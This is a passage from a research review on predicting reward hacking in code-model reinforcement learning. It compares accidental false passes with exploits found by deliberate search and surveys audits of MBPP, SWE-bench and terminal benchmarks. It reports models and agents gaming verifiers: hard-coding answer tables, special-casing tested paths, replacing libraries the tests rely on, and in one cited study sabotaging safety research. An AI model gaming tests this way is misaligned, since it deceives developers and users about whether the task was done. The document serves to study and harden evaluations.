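# Accidental false passes and deliberately found exploits as predictors of reward hacking in code models

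## How tests reward code models, and two ways to estimate their errors

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to make large language models better at programming, since a computer can score a program automatically by running it on a few test cases. But test cases cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program sometimes passes. It then gets the same reward as a correct one, and the model may start writing more programs like it.

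Developers want to know before a training run how serious reward hacking will be. They can count how often a model's ordinary mistakes happen to pass the tests, or they can deliberately search for wrong programs that pass. The two approaches can produce very different estimates for the same tests, and it is unclear which, if either, predicts what a model will do under training.

### The training loop

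The model being trained is called the policy. For any task, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and a rollout is one attempt sampled from that distribution. The verifier is the program that determines whether an answer earns reward. For code, it is usually a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give. Most tasks also come with a reference solution, a program accepted as correct that others can be compared with.

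In one round of training, the training software picks a task, samples several rollouts from the policy, and runs each resulting program on every test. A program that passes all of them gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. An update rule then makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each per update and made 768 updates per run, which comes to nearly 800,000 programs. People could read only a tiny fraction of these, so the tests are the only check on almost all of them.

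A common update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above the average for rollouts on the same task, and less likely if it is below. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, none differs from the average, so the task contributes nothing to the update. On hard tasks, all rollouts often fail, so some developers give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. Li and colleagues tried this with several models and found no reliable improvement over the all-or-nothing reward.

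*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, already describes this scheme. DeepSeek compiled the model's answers to competition problems and ran them against predefined test cases. Newer tasks are often larger but use the same loop. In these, the policy receives a whole software repository, frozen at some point in its history, with a description of a bug. Its answer is a patch, a set of edits to the code, and the verifier runs the project's tests on the patched repository. The reference solution is usually the fix that the project's maintainers adopted.

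### A task with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The suite has three tests, and the policy can see them:

```
second_largest([3, 1, 2])      should give 2
second_largest([10, 7, 8, 9])  should give 9
second_largest([5, 4])         should give 4
```

The reference solution removes duplicates, sorts what remains and takes the last value but one:

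```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Now consider an attempt by a policy that has simply forgotten about duplicates:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

This passes all three tests, because no list in them contains a repeated number. Given [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, where the right answer is 3. It is an honest mistake that happened to meet a lenient suite. A different rollout might contain this:

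```
def second_largest(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (10, 7, 8, 9): 9, (5, 4): 4}
    return answers[tuple(numbers)]
```

This program also passes the tests, by looking up the tested lists in a table. It stops with an error on any other input and never tries to find a second-largest value.

In a group of eight rollouts, suppose four match the reference, one mishandles duplicates, one is the table, and two return the second-smallest value by mistake. The two that return the second-smallest value fail two of the three tests and get 0. The other six all get 1, and the update raises their probabilities by the same rule. The reward does not distinguish the table from the program that mishandles duplicates, or either of them from a correct program.

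A suite of three tests is realistic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives an average of 3.1 tests per task for MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems. Answer tables also occur in practice. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch, found in the training data behind an open coding agent, that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent partway through a large training run had similarly tabulated the correct outputs for test inputs it could access.

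A false pass is a wrong program that the tests accept, so the careless program and the table both qualify. "Exploit" is a narrower term for a wrong program, or a kind of wrong program, that earns reward and that somebody found by deliberate search or that training brought out. Whether a program is an exploit depends on how it came about, not its text, so the version that forgets duplicates would be an exploit if an attacker submitted it.

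Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists specification gaming and reward gaming among the other names for it. Reward hacking is hard to measure because a successful hack is rewarded as if the task had been done. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial environment in which a policy can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the tests. A separate check of the arithmetic shows which it did. Ordinary programming tasks rarely allow such a clear check.

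Reward hacking matters for safety as well as code quality. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated settings, such as by sabotaging safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced this only in part with open models. However, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that misbehaviour rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

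### Counting accidents and searching for exploits

In the counting approach, one samples ordinary attempts from the policy, keeps those that pass the tests, and checks how many of them are wrong. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and flagged each one that passed the original MBPP tests but failed a far larger set of about a hundred tests for that task. Nobody asks the model to cheat, so the result reflects its ordinary mistakes.

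To search for exploits deliberately, Rajan gave a language model a bug report, the tests that a fix must pass and the opening lines of the reference fix, and asked it for up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed but behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. The results of such a search depend on the attacker's skill, how many attempts it gets and what it can see, so a percentage of hackable tasks means little unless it is reported with these details.

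Both approaches need a standard of correctness stricter than the tests being examined, and that standard can also be wrong. An automatically generated test may reject a correct program, and a patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a legitimate alternative fix, as Rajan acknowledges. Training could avoid tests altogether by rewarding only programs that a proof checker has shown to meet a formal specification on all inputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports good results from this approach, but it requires someone to write a specification, which most code lacks.

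The two estimates can differ even in the small example. If we add a fourth test, in which [5, 5, 3] should give 3, the program that forgets duplicates fails. It is then hard to think of an honest mistake that would pass, so the count of accidental passes drops to nearly zero. But the table needs only one more row to pass. An attacker who can see the tests will still find it immediately, so the task remains hackable, while an attacker who cannot see them will probably find nothing. The estimates differ because the count measures what the model writes now, whereas the search looks for wrong programs that could pass the tests. Both are relevant to training, which starts from the model's ordinary attempts and then favours whatever earned reward. After many updates, the policy may be writing programs that it almost never wrote at the start.

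### Who wants the number

The most obvious users of an error estimate are the people who assemble training tasks. Rajan says these curators need one figure before they commit computing power, the fraction of a task set that rewards incorrect solutions. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite an estimate that developers then spend about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. At those rates, a thousand tasks cost up to $2 million to buy and about $2.4 million more to use. If a tenth of the tasks reward wrong programs, the developer spends some of that money on training that makes the model worse.

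Their interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of a good task, and one founder of a company that sells such tasks said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Sellers could use a forecast to decide which tasks to fix first, and buyers could use it to decide which to refuse. A forecast would be less valuable if developers could simply monitor training and fix faults as they appeared, which is partly what Zarov and colleagues did. They had audited their environments beforehand but still found many faults during training. However, by the time developers catch a hack during training, the model has already been rewarded for it.

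### Four things to predict

Predicting reward hacking can mean predicting any of at least four different quantities, which we will call *where*, *whether*, *when* and *how much*.

The *where* target is the set of tasks on which training rewards wrong code. One measures it by calculating the share of each task's rewarded rollouts that are wrong. Zhang points out that these errors persist, unlike random noise in the reward. A fixed test suite that accepts a particular wrong program once will accept it every time, so the error does not average out over a long run. This target is the most useful one for deciding which tasks to repair.

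Whether reward hacking develops is a question of growth during training. If the tests reward wrong code at the same rate from the first step to the last, they are faulty, but the policy is not exploiting them any more than it did at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a strict criterion for reward hacking: the verifier must accept more answers than before while fewer answers are correct. In one of the paper's experiments, half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and acceptance rose while correctness fell throughout the recorded period. When only a tenth were wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness both rose. A looser criterion would count any sustained increase in hacked rollouts. The two criteria can disagree because a policy may get better at the task and also hack more often.

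The *when* target is the onset, the training step at which hacking passes a stated threshold. The threshold is a choice, and a lower one gives an earlier onset. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the policy every ten steps and dated an exploit's onset to the first of two consecutive tests in which its rate was at least five percentage points above its starting rate. Their verifiers were language models that graded mathematics answers, but the definition also works for test suites that grade code. A developer who knew the onset in advance could stop the run or inspect it closely before that step.

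*How much* refers to the true ability that the model loses by training on faulty tests. The reward curve doesn't show this loss because it includes the false passes. Measuring it requires training a second model on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing but better tests, and then comparing the two models on unfamiliar tasks under strict scoring. Zhang ran such an experiment. This loss is the most expensive of the four to measure, and arguably matters most to a developer who only wants a model that programs well.

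A forecast can succeed on one target and fail on another. Suppose that programs which forget duplicates make up a fifth of the passing rollouts on the second-largest task at the first step, and still a fifth at the end. Sixteen samples taken before training would very likely have revealed the fault and shown where it would occur. But its share never grew, so there was no onset to predict, and the loss of ability may be slight if the model would have kept making this mistake anyway. Suppose instead that the table appears once in 10,000 rollouts at the start and in most of them by step 200. The same sixteen samples would have had about one chance in 600 of including it. A deliberate search would have found the table within minutes, but would not have shown whether the policy would start using it at step 200, at step 20,000 or never.

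## How often wrong programs pass by accident

Researchers often use "false positive rate" for either of two percentages that can be calculated from a count of accidental passes. The natural false-pass rate, P(pass | wrong), is the share of wrong programs from a model's ordinary attempts that pass the tests. The false-pass share, P(wrong | pass), is the share of passing programs that are wrong.

The natural false-pass rate is the probability that a wrong program passes, so it describes how well the tests catch a model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call it the false-positive rate in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The share of passing programs that are wrong describes what training rewards, because every program that passes is rewarded. Most published measurements for code are shares of this kind.

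### The same rate with a different share

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task, and 300 are correct and pass. Of the 700 wrong programs, 35 also pass, so the natural false-pass rate is 35/700, or 5%. In total 335 programs pass, so the false-pass share is 35/335, or 10.4%.

On a harder task, the model gets only 20 of 1,000 attempts right. Of the 980 wrong programs, 49 pass, which is again 5%. In total, 69 programs pass, and 49 of them (71%) are wrong. The tests catch mistakes equally well on both tasks, but on the harder one most of the reward goes to wrong programs because the model writes so few correct ones.

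If *a* is the fraction of attempts that are correct, *f* is the natural false-pass rate, and every correct program passes, then:

```
false-pass share = f(1 - a) / (f(1 - a) + a)
```

When *a* is much smaller than *f*, nearly every pass is false. As *a* approaches 1, the share of passes that are false falls to zero, however lenient the tests are. A share measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to the share on hard ones. The rate is a better guide, but it depends on which mistakes the model makes as well as on the tests. On the second-largest task, the rate is 100% for a model whose only mistake is forgetting duplicates and zero for one whose only mistake is returning the second-smallest value.

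### Taking the measurement

Researchers can calculate the share from the number of ordinary attempts that pass the reward tests but fail a stronger check, if the prompt and settings match those used in training. To calculate the rate, they also need the number of wrong programs that failed the reward tests, so they have to keep the failed programs. They usually assume that all of these are wrong.

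The stronger check can be more tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built extra tests for programming-contest problems. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept only the tests on which human solutions gave the same output.

The alternative is to run each program next to the reference solution and compare their behaviour. In Rajan's version, a language model reads the bug report, the reference fix and the candidate patch, and writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The model also labels each input by whether the bug report describes that case. The script runs once on the candidate and twice on the reference, to expose any input whose result varies by chance.

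Small samples limit what either check can show about a single task. Zhang drew 16 attempts per task, but only a few passed on hard tasks. On one hard task, four programs passed and the extra tests flagged none, which is still compatible with a true false-pass share of 60%.

### Measured values

Zhang reports a figure of 15.30% for a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the original tests of MBPP, the collection of short Python problems described earlier. This figure is better read as a share than as a rate, because Zhang scores each task by the fraction of its *passing* samples that fail the extended tests. Zhang's measurements during training support this reading, because their denominator is explicitly the rewarded rollouts and the figure stays around 15%. Gupta and Joshi's survey instead treats the 15.30% as a rate, presenting it as the fraction accepted among samples that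 the extended tests reject.

The share of passing programs that are wrong can be much lower than the rate at which wrong programs pass, so confusing the two can make tests seem far stricter than they are. Zhang also tested two much stronger models on MBPP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the original tests in 1,442 of 1,512 attempts, and 217 of the passing programs failed the extended tests, a share of 15.0%. If we count the 70 attempts that failed the original tests as wrong too, then 217 of 287 wrong programs passed the original tests, a rate of 76%. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the share is 13.6% and the rate is 44%. Neither rate is exact, because the extended tests also flag some correct programs as wrong.

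Rajan examined three public sets of trajectories from repository tasks. A trajectory is a record of an agent's work on a task, including its final patch. The first set contains 5,016 trajectories from SWE-smith, a set of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Developers kept these trajectories because their patches passed the tests, then used them to fine-tune the open agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan compared one patch per task with the reference fix, in 12 repositories, and obtained results for 873 patches. A model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. The figures were 26 of 485 (5.4%) for the training data from R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real changes to software projects, and 9 of 384 (2.3%) for Open-SWE-Traces, which Nvidia released in October 2026.

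Rajan examined only passing patches, so these figures are all false-pass shares, with no corresponding rates. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym denominators leave out patches identical to the reference, but including them would lower each figure by less than a percentage point. The Open-SWE-Traces figure is probably too low because Rajan did not review the 164 patches that differed from the reference only on cases outside the bug report, or eight that only one of two screening models had flagged as wrong. If all eight were wrong, the share would be 4.4%.

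Many of the wrong fixes look like ordinary incomplete work. One patch in SWE-smith loads only 400 of the 589 components it should load. One in R2E-Gym sends a cookie to every subdomain of a website when the user has asked for the opposite. In two of the Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work that the maintainers had bundled into the same change, so a patch could ignore the bug report and still pass. A few wrong fixes are hard to call accidents, such as a SWE-smith patch that makes an exception for the exact path that the test checks. "Natural" therefore means only that nobody asked the model to exploit the tests, and some natural false passes may have been deliberate.

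Estimates for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, are also low. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 4 of 216 repairs that passed the tests and differed from the reference were wrong, or 1.85%. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.7%. Repairing a program also gives a model less room for undetected mistakes than writing one from scratch, because the model starts with a correct program into which bugs have been inserted, and the debugging benchmark includes only bugs that the tests are known to catch. The paper cites another study's estimate of 6.5%, from a sample of 101. No whole number out of 101 gives 6.5%, so that percentage must have a different denominator, and the two estimates are only loosely comparable.

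Chambon and colleagues measured the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass every test. Averaged over problems, it was 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% after they added more tests. People wrote those incorrect solutions for programming contests. A model makes different mistakes, so its accidental false-pass rate on the same tests could be higher or lower.

### When the stronger check is wrong

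A program that fails the stronger check is only a suspected false pass, because the check itself can be wrong, as it is for some tasks in the extended MBPP tests. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug that discards the longest run found so far, and the expected answers come from running that solution, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the right answer is 1. Another task is to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. Its reference solution also removes names with a capital after the first letter, which the task never mentions, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 extra tests.

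Such faults are common enough to change the estimate. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes that earned reward in training and found that only 47.57% were definitely wrong programs. If the same proportion held before training, a share of 15% would fall to about 7%.

*GVS5H* (2026) points out that LiveCodeBench compares a program's output with a single stored answer, character by character, even on contest problems with several valid answers. A correct program that prints a different valid answer fails. LiveCodeBench's own list of errors includes eleven earlier problems of this kind.

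Tests written by language models can be much worse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model-written suites wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs, mostly because the tests expected incorrect behaviour. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution cut that rate to 5% or less. Rajan saw the same problem on repository tasks, where 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Running new tests on the reference first is an easy and effective precaution, but it doesn't catch errors in the reference itself, as the run of capital letters shows.

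Comparing programs by running them avoids the need to write down expected answers, but someone must still decide which differences are mistakes. Of the 873 SWE-smith patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input. 169 patches (19.4%) did so on a case that the bug report describes, and the reviewer judged 60 of those (6.9% of all patches) to be wrong. It judged 91 harmless, typically because they returned results in a different order or format, and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. The estimate is therefore 60.7%, 19.4% or 6.9%, depending on what counts as wrong. The comparison can also miss mistakes, since it tries only a handful of inputs.

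The final step from 19.4% to 6.9% relies on judgement, and the two reviewers did not fully agree. Rajan's main reviewer was the model Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that Opus had called wrong, and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if we count only patches that both models called wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either called wrong. The two gave the same verdict on 79% of patches. Their kappa was 0.58, which is only moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

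A third reviewer, another copy of Opus 5.5 that had not seen the earlier verdicts, checked a random 40 of the 169. It agreed with the main review on 90% and with Sonnet on 88%. On R2E-Gym, the second model confirmed 25 of the 26 wrong fixes. But no person labelled any of these cases, and the same model family wrote the comparison scripts and performed every review, so any errors the models share would not show up as disagreement.

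For 55 of the 60 wrong fixes in SWE-smith, Rajan also produced a test that the reference passes and the patch fails. This is better evidence than a verdict alone because anyone can rerun the test. But it proves only that the two programs behave differently, and whether that difference means the patch fails the task depends on how one reads the bug report.

### TestJack's broader standard

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It audited 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five programming benchmarks and refuted 1,545 (34.4%).

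TestJack first has a language model break the task description into individual requirements. The model then looks for requirements that an attempt may have missed and writes tests for them. A test is kept only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second model, instructed to treat the task description as the only authority, reviews the remaining tests and discards any that demand behaviour the description doesn't ask for. If at least one test remains, TestJack counts the attempt as refuted. When a requirement is only implied and the description is ambiguous, TestJack may instead record a fault in the description without counting the attempt as refuted.

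TestJack's standard is broader than Rajan's. An attempt fails if it violates any requirement, including those only implied by the description and the project's documentation. Rajan's reviewers considered only patches that behaved differently on a case the bug report describes. TestJack also designs its tests around the weaknesses of each attempt, which makes it more likely to find an error. Its attempts come from benchmarks, many of which have long and detailed task descriptions, so the 34.4% and the 6.9% measure different things. On DeepSWE alone, TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan's rule, applied to a different set of leaderboard patches, confirmed 0.9% as wrong.

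TestJack's headline figure is a false-pass share. Yao and colleagues also report how many attempts failed on each benchmark, so we can calculate a rough natural false-pass rate by counting every failed attempt as wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passing | Refuted | False-pass share | Natural false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
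| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passing attempts that are wrong varies sevenfold, but the rate at which tests accept wrong attempts hardly changes. The cleanest comparison is between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where Yao and colleagues ran the same model with the same settings. The tests accepted about 24% of wrong attempts on both. The model passed 81% of attempts on Verified and 51% on Pro, and this difference alone is enough to raise the share of passing attempts that are wrong from 7.6% to 29.2%.

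DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weak tests of earlier benchmarks. Yao and colleagues take its high share of false passes as evidence that careful design does not remove the problem. That seems right, but the calculation gives little reason to think DeepSWE's tests are much worse than those of the other benchmarks. Models fail more of DeepSWE's tasks, so false passes make up a larger share of its passes.

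The close agreement between the rates may be partly luck. Two of the benchmarks contributed fewer than a hundred attempts each, and the mix of models differs between benchmarks. The tests also reject some correct attempts, so there were fewer wrong attempts than the calculation assumes, and the true rates are higher.

### What the number depends on

Task difficulty directly affects the share. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a system that wrote programs for contests, reports that additional tests and filtering cut its dataset's estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%. It also warns that estimates tend to be lower when problems are simpler or fewer samples are drawn. A developer who measures the share on a benchmark that the model mostly solves will get a low figure, which may not apply to the harder tasks where the model has the most left to learn.

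The choice of check can matter just as much. Yao and colleagues compared three checks on the same 2,931 passing attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS, an existing tool that strengthens each task's tests once without looking at any attempts, rejected 8.5%. The full TestJack audit rejected 43%. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, rejected 64%. The full audit upheld only about half of the cheaper version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. An ambiguity that would otherwise affect one attempt can cause every attempt at the task to be rejected once it is built into a test.

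How often wrong programs pass also depends on the model that wrote them. A model that improves under testing will tend to lose the mistakes that tests catch and keep those they miss, so a wrong program from a strong model may be more likely to pass than one from a weak model. The high rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro on MBPP are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect in a verifier that judges answers without a reference. It passed 32% of wrong answers from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one.

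The same effect can occur within a single training run. As the policy gets better at the task, the rate can rise even if the tests don't change, while the share may fall because more of the attempts are correct. Gupta and Joshi suspect that measurements on a fixed set of programs understate how often a policy in training will produce false passes that it can learn to exploit, but they found no study that measured this directly.

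## How many tasks accept a wrong program when someone searches for one

Researchers who search on purpose for wrong programs that pass usually report the share of tasks on which they found one, which we will call worst-case exploitability:

```
worst-case exploitability = tasks on which the attacker finds an exploit / tasks attacked
```

The number of tasks found to accept a wrong program depends on the tests, the attacker, the attacker's budget and what the attacker can see. The attacker is usually a language model told to pass the tests without doing the task. Its budget may be a number of attempts, a time limit or a sum of money. It may see only the task description, or it may also see the tests, the verifier's code or part of the reference solution.

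Changing any one of these can change the result a lot. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacker on 180 tasks with two levels of knowledge about the grading. When the attacker had only a general description of the grading system, 14 of its 139 completed attempts (10%) passed because of weak tests. When it could also read the code that graded each task, 33 of 168 (20%) did.

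Measuring the true worst case would require an attacker that could try every possible program. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Almost no test suite fails every wrong solution. If the tests leave out any input, some program, like the answer table for the second-largest task, passes every test and gets that input wrong. In the true worst case, close to 100% of tasks therefore accept a wrong program, whether their test suites are good or bad, so this figure would not help a developer decide which tasks to repair.

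Measured figures are more useful because real attackers are limited. Each figure is a lower bound on the worst case, provided the programs it counts really are wrong, because a task that rejects every wrong program from one attacker may still accept one from a stronger or better-informed attacker.

### An audit of 49 bug-fixing tasks

Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. They were the benchmark's first 50 tasks, excluding one whose reference fix failed in Rajan's setup. All 49 come from the astronomy library Astropy or the web framework Django.

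The attacker saw the bug report, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a warning that its exploit must not be that fix. It rated its confidence in each patch, and Rajan ran only those it rated at least 7 out of 10. Each patch ran in the task's container, an isolated copy of the software environment the benchmark normally uses for grading.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 different tasks. Rajan compared the text of each passing patch with the reference fix and found that five were the same apart from trivial differences in formatting or wording. Rajan then ran the other 20, which covered 11 tasks, alongside the reference on a range of inputs, as in the audits of training data. Eighteen of the 20 behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and each of the 11 tasks had at least one such patch. The rate is therefore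 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, counted all 14 tasks and reported 28.6%.

Most of the 18 patches either hard-code values from the tests or handle only part of the bug. This was also a very cheap attack, costing $1.43 in model usage for the whole sample. Rajan then repeated it with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference and three times without it. The percentages for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs:

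| Attacker | Sees part of the reference fix | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker, Sonnet 5.5, found exploits on more than twice as many tasks, although the tests were the same. Its three runs with the excerpt found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but not always the same ones. It hacked 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) in at least one run, so tripling the budget raised the rate from 58% to 71%. The similar counts don't show how typical these tasks are. With a sample of 49, sampling error could move the 57.8% by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and other projects may have better or worse tests than Astropy and Django.

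The last column of the table counts a task only if a passing patch differs from the reference on an input stated in the bug report, to screen out legitimate alternative fixes. This cuts the rates by about two-thirds. Reading the Sonnet 4 patches turned up clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), which is between its rates under the two counts. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8% may include tasks whose only "exploits" are acceptable fixes.

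The 32.0% rate for Sonnet 5.5 is the more relevant of the two to training, because a policy in training would not see the reference fix either. But the attacker still saw the tests, which SWE-bench tasks normally hide from the model.

### Attackers that submit the correct fix

Although the attacker was told to cheat, 28 of the 91 patches that passed across the three runs without the excerpt (31%) were the reference fix. With the excerpt, only 6 of the 141 passing patches (4%) were.

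Rajan's explanation is that many of these bugs need only a small change. When a fix is one or two lines, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, and a wrong patch that passes takes more effort to write. The attacker sometimes labelled its own patch as correct, with a name such as "minimal true fix". When the excerpt was available, it showed the attacker which patch to avoid. Sonnet 5.5 may also have memorised the fixes, because SWE-bench Verified is public and its tasks come from well-known projects. Rajan's experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

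An attacker's passing patch does not prove that the tests accept wrong code, because the patch may be correct. In the runs without the excerpt, an average of 24 of the 49 tasks had a passing patch. An auditor who counted every pass as an exploit would have reported 49% instead of 32.0%. Comparing the text is enough to catch exact copies, but catching correct fixes that are written differently requires running the programs.

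Keeping the full patches also matters. Rajan attacked 20 tasks from R2E-Gym with Sonnet 4 and got usable results on 16. Four of the 16 had a passing patch, but on two of those, every passing patch seemed, from the attacker's own description, to behave the same as the reference. Rajan had stored only excerpts of the patches and could not run them again, so the number of tasks that accepted a wrong patch is somewhere from 2 to 4 of the 16.

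### A larger audit of terminal tasks

The largest of these searches covered terminal tasks, in which an agent uses a command line on an isolated computer to do things like configure a server or train a model. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) probed 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers. Each attacker got the task description and instructions to look for shortcuts, but could not see the verifier's code. The attackers hacked 323 tasks, or 16%.

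Zhong and colleagues had a language model read the record of each of the 4,848 runs that passed and decide whether the attacker had cheated or had solved the task. They did not compare the results with a reference solution. The model classified 75% of the runs as hacks, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then checked by hand the first 49 tasks with at least one confirmed hack and found no mistakes. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and the first 49 tasks may not be typical of the others.

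The discarded runs again include some in which the attacker solved the task legitimately. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the audit's dataset, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1,027 of its 2,462 attack runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 38 of 2,163. In most of the confirmed hacks, the attacker submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In others, it replaced a program or library that the tests relied on, which more test cases would not necessarily prevent.

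Bercovich and colleagues report that the attackers made over 40,000 attempts in the first stage, about 21 per task, using several models and prompts. These attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, and only those went on to a more thorough second stage, which confirmed 331. The attackers did not try the other tasks again, so a more persistent search would probably have found more tasks that accept a wrong program.

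The published counts from this audit differ. The figure of 1,968 tasks includes some twice because the benchmarks overlap; 1,860 are distinct. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report the same numbers of passing runs and hacks but 409 hackable tasks, or 22% of the 1,860. All of the additional hackable tasks come from Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks (15%) to 47 of 89 (53%), and the reason for the increase is unclear. The overall rate is similar in both versions, but the rate for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is too uncertain to rely on.

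In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, try to hack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The models saw the task description alone, the description with hints from publicly documented exploits, or the description with the verifier's code. The table gives the share of tasks hacked in at least one of three attempts and, in brackets, the share of single attempts that succeeded.

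| Attacker | Task description only | With documented exploits | With the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% (23.2%) | 46.1% (23.2%) | 95.1% (83.3%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6% (43.5%) | 99.0% (88.2%) | 98.0% (82.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% (69.9%) | 100.0% (95.4%) | 100.0% (99.3%) |

When given only the description, Claude Opus 5 hacked more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models hacked nearly every task once they could read the verifier's code, so access to the code made up for most of the difference in ability. Hints from documented exploits helped the two stronger models a great deal but did not raise Gemini's success rate per attempt.

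Allowing three attempts instead of one also raised Gemini's success rate, from 23.2% to 37.3% of tasks. If every attempt had the same 23.2% chance, three attempts would succeed on about 55% of tasks. The increase was smaller because Gemini's successes were concentrated on certain tasks. Auditors therefore cannot work out the result of a larger search from the average success rate of a smaller one.

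These percentages are not estimates for terminal tasks in general, because Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that a weaker model could solve legitimately. They also used GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the three attackers, to judge whether a pass was a hack.

### Attacks on newer benchmarks

Benchmark developers have responded to such findings by repairing their tasks. Rajan tested how well several benchmarks released in 2026 resist attack. Claude Sonnet 5.5 normally made two attempts per task, one with only the information an ordinary agent would have and one in which it also saw the tests. Rajan used a stricter confirmation rule than the audit of 49 tasks, counting a passing attack as a hack only if it failed an additional test, or a corrected verifier, that the reference solution passed.

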